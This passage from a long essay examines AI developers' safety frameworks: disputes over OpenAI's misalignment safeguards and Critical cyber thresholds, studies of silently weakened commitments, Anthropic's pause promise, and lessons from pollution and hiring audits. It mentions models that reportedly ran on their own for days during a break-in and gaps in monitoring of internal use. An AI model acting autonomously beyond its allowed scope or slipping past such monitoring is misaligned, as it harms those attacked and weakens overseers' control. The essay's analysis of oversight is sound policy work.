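OpenAI's reply has fewer steps:

1. The framework requires these safeguards only if the model also has long-range autonomy.
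2. GPT-5.3-Codex did not show long-range autonomy in indirect tests, and OpenAI's experts agreed.
3. OpenAI therefore did not need the safeguards and kept to its framework.

OpenAI's own publications support most of the Midas Project's factual premises. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", though the system card more cautiously says OpenAI had no definitive evidence of this. Staff evidently used the model, because OpenAI monitored all internal use of Codex through its standard tools. It is less clear how widely they used it, and the table gives no number for "large-scale". OpenAI also acknowledged that its monitoring reviewed the model's activity too late to prevent harm, and so would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal use.

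The dispute therefore depends mainly on what the table requires. A reader who wants to know what OpenAI must do would naturally look in the safeguards column, which has no condition about autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote on X that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI's reading has some support elsewhere in the framework. A second table lists long-range autonomy as a capability for further research. As a potential response, it lists requiring a report on misalignment safeguards if the model is High in any tracked category. This appears in the row on autonomy, which suggests that OpenAI had in mind models with both long-range autonomy and a High rating. If a High rating were enough by itself, OpenAI would also have needed such a report for its earlier GPT-5 models, which it had treated as High for biology. A critic could answer that OpenAI had neglected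 to write those reports.

At least one outside reader noticed early that the rule was unclear. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post from April 2025, summarises the rule as the Midas Project later did, but adds the word "probably". On balance, the Midas Project's reading fits the safeguards column better. OpenAI's reading is possible, but the company published it in the document announcing the model, when it had an obvious interest in the answer. Whichever reading is correct, the Midas Project is right that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release.

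Another weakness in the reply is that OpenAI had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests how well a model completes tasks on a computer. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped global rankings for completing tasks autonomously. GPT-5.3-Codex also succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, and OpenAI itself thought these results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the challenges in an outside firm's test of multi-stage attacks.

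OpenAI classed the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but concluded that the model lacked long-range autonomy because nobody had demonstrated it. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, it would have needed the misalignment safeguards even under its own reading of the commitment.

A prosecutor who won on all these points would still have to prove what "High standard" required, using an appendix of examples and a column headed "guidelines". California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It may also become harder to tell which document contains the legal commitment, because in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets its duties in California and the EU, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

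### Had a model reached "Critical"?

A second argument began in July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in involved the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. Critics asked whether the models had reached Critical, the level above High. At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

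A model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

According to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models…*, Calvin thought the unreleased model looked "awfully like" a Critical one. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, agreed that this was the plain reading, but he saw that OpenAI could argue that the models had exploited unknown flaws but not flaws "of all severity levels", which might include those that give an attacker control of a computer's operating system. That argument would not cover the other way to qualify as Critical, where OpenAI would have to argue that the strategy was not really new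 or the target not really well defended, both of which are matters of degree.

OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the threshold and promised a technical report instead. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it had assessed previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, but it gave no separate rating for the unreleased model in the incident. It also said it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the break-in.

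OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the consequences of the announcement. The company required stricter security for work on Astra and paused many tasks that did not yet meet the new requirements. It had also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold while smaller runs continued.

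It is hard to tell whether this satisfied the promise to halt. The framework requires a halt when a model reaches Critical, but OpenAI had found only that Astra might have done so. It is also unclear whether the new security rules were the "Critical standard" that would allow work to resume, and whether "further development" includes small training runs. OpenAI accepted considerable cost and delay, so the framework seems to have influenced its conduct despite the loose wording, but an outsider can't tell whether the framework required a longer or more complete pause.

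The July incident also revived the argument from February. The models reportedly operated on their own for days, which looks like long-range autonomy, and OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 as High. Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were. OpenAI later explained that it had mainly monitored internal use of its leading models and the training runs it considered riskiest, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. Whether that broke the commitment depends partly on whether a test counts as "large-scale internal deployment", which was already unclear in February.

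### Do precise promises go out of date?

OpenAI calls its framework "a living document", and there is a reasonable case for leaving some of it open. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August as its models approached Critical, and most of the old text dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Tests become outdated even faster. OpenAI introduced a set of simulated network attacks in April 2025 and had expanded it three times by the following February. A promise to act at a particular score on the original set would soon have meant little.

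Precise rules can also encourage people to meet the wording of a rule and neglect its purpose. California's wetland permit holders could meet every condition about vegetation and still produce a poor marsh. An AI developer required to stay below a fixed test score might similarly stop looking for dangers the test misses. OpenAI warns that even a model that does very well on all three of its main cybersecurity tests has not necessarily reached the company's High capability threshold, because the tests leave out much of what a real attack involves.

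These objections apply mainly to the trigger and the action. A named signatory, a deadline and a duty to publish evidence don't become obsolete when a model improves. OpenAI could have kept its technical thresholds flexible and still promised to publish, two weeks before each release, which safeguards it thought the framework required and why. The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex would then have begun before the launch. A performance standard also leaves room for new methods, since a company can replace one safeguard with another as long as the result is at least as good.

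A framework could specify in advance how to treat doubt about capabilities that nobody can measure well. It might require the company to assume that a model has long-range autonomy until a good test shows otherwise. This rule would delay some harmless models and make them more expensive, so it would be excessive for minor risks. But OpenAI already accepts this kind of rule for cybersecurity, where it applies High safeguards to models that may not need them.

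Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic while the technology is uncertain, and suggest that outside auditors could check what a company actually does even where its public promises are loose. Without such audits, a crude rule may be more useful to outsiders than a sophisticated one that only the company can apply. xAI's limit on lying in the MASK test was crude, but anyone could see that Grok Code Fast 1 had exceeded it, and xAI had to defend the exception in public.

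## Changing the plan after it has been approved

xAI's numerical limit on lying lasted until June 2026. The framework that xAI published that month has general "risk acceptance criteria" in its place, with no figure for the MASK test, and xAI gave no account of the change, according to Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*. Naver's promise to evaluate its models every three months, or after a sixfold rise in performance, also disappeared in its next version, though Naver mentioned this in a press release. Precise wording makes a breach easy to show, but only for as long as the company keeps the wording.

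### Updates, announced weakenings and silent weakenings

An *update* follows a change in the facts. Suppose a quarry company promised to protect a barn where bats live. If the bats move to another barn, the company should protect the new one. Canada's directive requires departments to revise their assessments for this kind of reason. An organisation can also weaken its plan by demanding less of itself. In an *announced weakening*, it admits this and explains why. In a *silent weakening*, it leaves this out of its account of the revision.

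An outsider who has both versions of a plan, along with the organisation's explanation, can sort most changes with three questions:

1. Does the new version allow anything that would have breached the old one? If not, the change is not a weakening.
2. Does the organisation's explanation identify the commitment and admit that it now requires less? If not, treat the change as a silent weakening.
3. Does the stated reason rest on a fact about the risk that outsiders can check, and does the new version control the risk as well as the old one did? If so, the change is an update. Otherwise it is an announced weakening.

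The quarry company's change passes. The company can now demolish the old barn under the new plan, but it has explained why, and anyone can check where the bats are. An organisation that had a good reason but never published it would fail the second question, which seems fair because outsiders can't assess a reason they haven't seen.

The third question takes the most judgement. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, explaining that it no longer thought the level it had set for those abilities required such safeguards. That reason concerns the risk, but an outsider would need to know a good deal about the models to check it.

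### The Silent Revision study

Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, set out to gather all the published versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks. Seven had at least two labelled versions, for a total of 19 revisions. The study traces 12 of these in full and leaves out most of Anthropic's smaller revisions and Google DeepMind's first revision.

Zhu compared the two versions one commitment at a time, covering every strength from "must" to "may". For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the newer one and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Zhu put new commitments in a separate category. Zhu classed a change as material if it altered the commitment's scope, its threshold, who had to act, how firmly it bound the company, what the company would disclose or what a test result would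 lead to. A change that strengthened a commitment in some ways and weakened it in others counted as a weakening.

Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of each material change, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Some accounts mentioned only the topic of the change. For example, Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, then changed this to at least every twelve. Zhu counts this change as partially announced because Microsoft's changelog described it only as "adjusting the update cadence".

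| Revision | Material changes | Not clearly announced | Of which not mentioned at all | Weakened, as a share of changes to existing commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
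| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
| xAI, four revisions | 88 | No account | No account | 65% |

(Both middle columns are shares of all material changes in that revision.)

The companies other than xAI made 392 material changes. They clearly announced 140 of them (36 per cent), partially announced 134 (34 per cent) and did not mention 118 (30 per cent). Zhu's headline figure of 64 per cent combines the last two groups, so it overstates the share of changes that the companies did not mention at all.

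Across all 12 revisions, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments (75 per cent) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. The companies also added 173 new commitments. If every addition counts as a strengthening, the share falls to 48 per cent of all changes.

Companies did not clearly announce 70 per cent of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52 per cent of those that strengthened one. The rates were similar, at 33 and 30 per cent, for changes they did not mention at all. The difference is therefore mostly in how they described the changes they did mention. When a change weakened a commitment, they more often gave the topic without saying whether the commitment had become weaker or stronger.

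A Claude model from Anthropic did the first round of coding, which produced 710 rows. Zhu checked 244 of these individually and sampled 45 of the rest, changing one. Three fresh runs of the model then coded everything again. Zhu re-examined the 249 rows on which any run disagreed, had new copies of the model code those rows without seeing the earlier answers, and settled the remaining disagreements by going back to the documents. After this re-examination, the share of changes that companies did not mention at all fell from 53 to 30 per cent, because many turned out to be partially announced. The 64 per cent figure had been 67 before, so it is much more robust.

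No person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Zhu also wrote the coding rules, held the hypothesis and settled the disputes, and all the models that helped came from one of the companies under study. Two more Claude models coded a sample of 50 rows and agreed closely with Zhu on whether commitments had weakened. Agreement on whether companies had announced the changes fell below the level that the method requires even for tentative conclusions. Zhu has released the quotations behind every code, so readers can redo the coding.

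The percentages also depend on whether changes are counted by section or by commitment. Counted by section, 49 per cent of changes lacked a clear announcement. The study does not compare AI developers with other industries, so it cannot show whether they are unusually secretive. Zhu does not infer a motive. The employees who write a changelog may describe the themes they had in mind and overlook individual promises that changed.

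Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 ran to about 14,000 words but omitted 27 of the 86 material changes. A redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, works better. In the one redlined revision that Zhu traced, the redline showed all five material changes, while the two accompanying summaries clearly described only three. Anthropic has published redlines for five of the eight revisions that Zhu lists, but not for version 3.0, its largest revision.

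Some changes come without a new version number. By late March 2025, Meta had replaced its framework with a file that was still labelled 1.1 but no longer covered models that only matched the most capable ones available. A reader who had downloaded the earlier file would have had no reason to look for another.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contained the best-known promise to stop. The first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training or delay deployment whenever its ability to build more capable models exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures.

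Version 2.0, released in October 2024, dropped that sentence. If Anthropic could not immediately put the required safeguards in place, it would now "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Zhu classes this as a silent weakening. Anthropic could answer that interim measures had to give the same level of assurance as the full safeguards, and that the policy still promised a pause in some circumstances. But Anthropic wrote in the changelog that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, which gave readers little reason to look for a change. In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing the policy as a public commitment of that kind.

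Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. From version 2 onwards, a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It keeps the safeguards that Anthropic already had in place, but many of the stronger ones that it had once planned to adopt are now recommendations. It promises to delay development in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress into one:

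- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

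A third promise is to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a competitor adopts at comparable cost. This doesn't necessarily involve a delay. Neither of the two situations covers the case that worries critics most, in which several companies have dangerous models and at least one of those companies is careless.

In exchange, Anthropic promised a public list of nonbinding safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report will explain whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify their risks, with outside review in some cases.

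Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for changing its policy. Its tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the thresholds did little to persuade governments or other companies to act. Federal politics had turned towards competitiveness. Some of the strongest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which found that the highest level of security was "currently not possible". It could have defined its future safeguards so loosely that it would always comply, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

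The policy also argues that if one developer paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund add that the old rule gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could have meant a pause.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything. Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of version 3.0, had already responded to this kind of complaint in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments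 if competitors did not make similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

Both sides have a point, because the promise was in the opening sentence and the warning was in a footnote. Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct the stronger impression. But they came to prefer the new policy, because they doubted Anthropic would ever have paused and thought an honest, weaker promise was better than one it would not keep. They still worry that a report admitting high risk will not draw public attention the way a pause would have.

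*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a share prospectus in which Anthropic stated on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic based this on expectations of future models, not observations of current ones. Under version 2.2 of its policy, a model that could do the work of a junior researcher would have obliged Anthropic to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 has a single, higher threshold for AI research and commits the company at that point mainly to pursuing its non-binding goals and reporting on them.

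Anthropic then slowed down anyway. It delayed the initial training of its next model from November until January, by at least six weeks, to improve security, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it also paused the general release of new advanced models. A company can evidently pause without having promised to. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping or pausing AI development in general was "both infeasible and undesirable". If Anthropic had kept to its schedule, an outsider would have struggled to show that it had broken any commitment.

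### Four other developers

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned promises to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a questionnaire, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts reviewed the evidence on 37 indicators in six areas and graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew about. Each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. For safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D.

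These grades are opinions, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers were already worried about advanced AI. The institute also had to assume that companies' official reports were truthful. Its finding about pauses is easier to check than the grades, because anyone can compare the published frameworks.

OpenAI's 2025 revision allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a model at the High or Critical level without comparable protection. The changelog listed this weakening. The same revision also dropped a promise to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing, and left outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion. This second change was not among the changelog's 12 items.

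Google DeepMind had defined one of its thresholds as AI progress becoming substantially faster ("e.g. 2x") than in 2020 to 2024. It removed the figure and the dates in version 3.0 of its framework, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Zhu found 17 changes in that version that weakened the framework, none of which the company had clearly announced. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled its earlier promises to pause.

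Meta was more candid, stating in its changelog that the measure for high-risk models had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". It also added 57 commitments in the same revision, and the institute moved Meta from sixth place to fourth overall.

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. The loss of the MASK limit may have mattered less than it seems, however, because the institute found that xAI had no procedure connecting its thresholds to its decisions about deployment.

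One of the institute's reviewers objected that under all these frameworks, a company need not apply its rules strictly if its competitors do not. Suppose two developers each promise ten days of testing unless the other does less. If one cuts its testing to five days, the other may follow, and each can then cite the other as its reason for not going back to ten.

### California's rule for deleting a measure

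Under California's environmental law, an agency can't drop a mitigation measure just by announcing the change. In the leading case, *Napa Citizens for Honest Government v. Napa County Board of Supervisors* (2001), a county revised its plan for industrial land around its airport and left out measures it had adopted with the original plan.

The state appeals court accepted that circumstances change and that an agency may delete a measure. But it required the agency to state a legitimate reason and support it with substantial evidence, meaning facts, reasonable inferences from facts, or expert opinion based on facts. Courts normally defer to local authorities on planning, but this court called for less deference because the county had presumably investigated the measure before adopting it. If the reason is missing or the evidence doesn't support it, the plan is invalid without the measure.

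A later decision, *Katzeff v. California Department of Forestry and Fire Protection* (2010), involved trees that a logging plan had preserved as a windbreak for the neighbours. A later owner wanted to cut them down under an exemption that normally needed little review. The court held that neither the passage of time nor a new application allowed the state to let a landowner destroy a mitigation measure without first reviewing whether it was still needed.

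Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy would satisfy part of this test. The company explained its reasons at length and published its first Risk Report with the new policy, which is at least a fresh look at the risks. It is less clear that the company had enough evidence for the change. Its main argument was that if it paused alone, careless developers could take the lead, but it concedes in the policy that "this situation has not yet arisen". A court could accept a well-founded forecast, though it would probably ask why Anthropic needed to drop the promise before the forecast came true, especially when the old policy had an escape clause.

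In California, an agency that changes an approved mitigation plan must defend its decision in court if opponents sue. No court would ask the same of a company that changes its AI safety framework. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body within the company's own structure.

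### A safeguard lowered the day before release

The invented developer from the earlier example promised two weeks of outside testing for models that could help someone make a biological weapon, but has tested one for only three days. This time, a competitor is about to launch a similar model. On Monday the directors change "two weeks" to "three days" in the framework, and the company releases its model the next day.

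The company would have broken its framework by releasing the model on Sunday, but it complies by releasing on Tuesday, even though the model, the tests and the danger are the same. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish the change and a justification, so the public might not learn of the shorter testing until four weeks after the release. A prosecutor might argue that the old framework still applied until the company published the new one. A careful company would publish the change on Monday night to avoid that argument.

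A notice rule exposes a change that the company hoped nobody would find by comparing the two versions. It also creates a dated record, which would help journalists, customers and investigators see that the change came one day before the release. How much the rule reveals depends on what the notice must contain. The company could satisfy a duty to justify its changes with a sentence about "more flexible testing arrangements". The European code of practice also requires a changelog explaining how and why a framework has changed, and signatories must send each update to the AI Office within five working days, but Zhu argues that a vague entry could satisfy the changelog requirement too. His study found no improvement after SB 53 took effect. Companies failed to announce 60 per cent of changes clearly in the three earlier revisions and 67 per cent in the five later ones. Zhu proposes requiring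 developers to list every material change and its direction. A redline would largely meet that requirement.

But the notice rule would not stop the release, even if the company followed it fully by writing, "We cut testing from two weeks to three days because a competitor is about to launch." Only a rule that requires someone else to approve a weaker plan could stop it. Under a test like California's, the company would have to show that three days of testing would find what two weeks would, or give another reason supported by the evidence. The competitor's launch would not meet that test because it is not evidence about the model.

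Re-approval has drawbacks. Someone has to understand the safeguards well enough to judge the change, and a slow regulator could delay sensible corrections. Companies might also make fewer promises if they needed permission to withdraw them. Requiring re-approval only for changes that weaken the plan would help, since a developer could then add or strengthen a safeguard at any time. There would still be arguments about which changes weaken a plan, and Zhu's 54 changes that went in both directions suggest there would be many.

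A waiting period would address the Monday meeting with less burden. The law could let a developer weaken its framework at any time, but apply the weaker version only to models whose testing began after it published the change. The company could still choose three days of testing for its next model, but it would have to decide before knowing the test results or its competitor's launch date.

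## Who checks, who pays them and what they may see

A waiting period for weaker safeguards works only if someone outside the company can find out when testing of a model began. The company and some of its employees know the date, but a regulator or auditor has to get it from them or from their records. Most other commitments raise the same difficulty.

### Four sources of evidence

Evidence about whether an organisation kept its promises can come from the organisation itself, a regulator, an outside auditor or an insider. These sources differ in how free they are to report bad news, how much they can see and how well they understand what they see.

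| Source | Independence | Access | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation's own report | None | Complete | Usually high |
| Regulator | Usually high, though political pressure can reduce it | As much as the law lets it demand | Uneven, and often thinly spread |
| Outside auditor | Depends on who chooses and pays the auditor | As much as the contract or the law allows | Often high |
| Insider | Depends on protection against dismissal | Deep, but mostly limited to the insider's own work | High in the insider's own field |

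The hospital that promised to delete patient data never scheduled the deletion. Its database manager could find the failure in a minute but might prefer not to report it. A regulator could demand the records but would need a reason to choose this hospital from hundreds. An auditor with access to the database would have to tell a paying client that it had broken the law. A technician who noticed the old files could report them at once but might lose their job for it.

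An organisation's own report isn't verification, because nobody else has checked it. Regulators and auditors still usually start from these reports, since collecting all the evidence themselves would cost too much.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Most of the factories described here hire and pay a private firm to do the audit. The firm's staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and send a report to the state's pollution control board. The rules were strict on paper. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, a firm could not audit the same factory for more than three consecutive years, and the board could disqualify an auditor who filed a false report.

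*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an audit market that had stopped producing reliable information. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping some measurements and making up the results.

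Working with the board, the researchers took 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile plants. They put a randomly chosen half under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the rest under the old system. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
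- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the back-check from the auditor's reading for each pollutant. They divided each difference by the standard deviation of the back-checks, a measure of how widely those readings varied, to make errors on different pollutants comparable. They averaged the scores for water and air separately, then averaged the two results. An auditor whose readings matched the back-checks exactly scored zero.

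Near the end of the second year, the engineering colleges also back-checked a sample of factories still under the old rules. Those factories' auditors had no warning that this might happen, and the results did not affect their pay.

Those visits showed that auditors under the old system often underreported pollution. Auditors had reported 93 per cent of the factories as within the limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but the back-checks found 59 per cent over it. Among the auditors' readings, 73 per cent were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the back-check readings. A reading in that range is compliant without being suspiciously low. Across all the pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

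The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some dishonesty remained, since the auditors' readings for chimney particles still clustered below the limit more than the back-checks did. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution at the factories where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

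The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions directly, leaving out factories that were also part of a separate experiment with extra inspections. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

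The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts in pollution and could cut a great deal while remaining over the limit. For one measure of organic waste in water, the average back-check at factories whose wastewater got no further treatment was 191 milligrams per litre, against a limit of 30. Duflo and colleagues say the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts because the board reserved closure warnings and electricity disconnections mainly for extreme violations, so the worst polluters had the most to fear from an honest report.

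The result on emissions is less certain than the result on reporting. A few very dirty factories under the old rules account for part of the difference, and when the researchers capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, partly because those factories had a record of violations. They estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought $7,300 in benefits, but call these numbers "far from definitive".

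### Which parts of the package mattered

The experiment shows that the whole package worked, but not how much each part contributed. Every factory under the new rules got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, and the sample was too small to test them separately. A legislature that adopted only central payment could not cite the 80 per cent figure as support.

The parts probably depend on one another. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would win business even with occasional back-checks. If the researchers had assigned auditors but never checked their work, a factory could have bribed its auditor. An auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling has a reason to skip it, no matter who assigned the job.

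The accuracy bonus is the one part with some evidence of its own. Reported pollution had been falling at the factories under the new rules, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, with no similar jump at the other factories. But every factory under the new rules switched to the bonus at the same time, so the researchers could not compare those with and without it, and something else might have changed that season.

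The evidence on back-checks is more limited. Auditors reported more accurately at factories under the old rules after a recent back-check on one of their clients, perhaps because they realised that those factories could now be back-checked too. Higher pay alone probably would have done little, since an unmonitored auditor can keep the extra money without reporting more accurately.

Even the full package depended on the regulator acting on what it learned. In the year before the experiment, the board had cut off the utilities of about one in ten of these factories. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the back-checkers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

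### Promises that the EPA counted but did not check

The United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviews other federal agencies' environmental impact statements without an auditor's conflict of interest. It comments on each draft, and the other agency responds in the final version. *The EPA's Comments Improve the Environmental Impact Statement Process* (2013), a report by the EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, examined ten of the 218 final statements the EPA received in 2012 and found that the comments had improved most of the ten. One agency, for example, switched to a process that would use less water.

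The EPA reported that agencies had mitigated 75 per cent of the significant impacts it had identified, above its target of 70 per cent. But it counted an impact as mitigated once the final statement contained a suitable response, even if the measures were not yet in place. One agency disclosed $4.2 million in funds to reduce health effects in poor and minority communities. Under its method, the EPA would have given full credit for that promise even if the agency never spent the money.

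The EPA could have found out more, because federal regulations at the time required an agency to tell commenters, on request, how its adopted measures were progressing. The EPA's own 1984 policy also allowed staff to follow up on selected projects. Staff instead considered their work finished when the final statement appeared, and the EPA blamed limited resources. Three of the five regional leads the inspector general's team interviewed thought selective follow-up was necessary.

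The inspector general recommended that, and the EPA agreed to prepare a plan by December 2013 and carry it out as resources allowed. The 2013 findings don't include how many promises the agencies broke, because nobody had inspected the finished projects. The right to request progress reports came from regulations that the Council on Environmental Quality has since removed, so the EPA would now need another legal basis or the other agency's cooperation to get these reports.

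### New York City's hiring tools

New York City relies on both private auditors and a city department. Its Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, requires employers to get a yearly independent bias audit of software that plays a dominant part in hiring or promotion. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If a tool passes 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.6 (30/50). Employers must publish a summary of the audit and disclose their use of the tool to candidates.

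The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. A team led by researchers at Cornell University looked at 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and notices to candidates from 13. Both figures are under 5 per cent, but they aren't compliance rates, because the law may not cover the other employers. According to PYMNTS's trade report on the study, *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, some experts expected many employers to ignore the law unless the city enforced it, and nobody could verify the information that employers did publish.

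The city also gave auditors little direction. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify how an auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. Employers can exclude some historical data from the audit, such as data from a particular period, as long as they disclose the choice. Two auditors could therefore reach different results on the same tool without either breaking the rules.

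The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, New York City's AI hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. The department had reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one problem. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that these concerned the audits' quality, independence, data and methods, and how companies had posted the results.

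The 17 are potential violations, and one company could account for several of them. But even if only a third were confirmed, the department would have missed most of the problems. Both teams were reviewing published audits, so better access doesn't explain the gap. The difference was probably due to care and expertise, since the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Neither count includes employers that published nothing.

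For those employers, the department depended mostly on complaints. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline, 75 per cent of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Many real applicants would not call at all, since a person rejected by software may never learn that the employer used it.

The department replied that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The lack of evidence is weak reassurance because the department's complaint line didn't work. The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. These included better training and closer review of the audits. It declined to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding unreported violations, or to investigate all 17 possible violations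 the Comptroller had identified.

### Testing a model and checking a company

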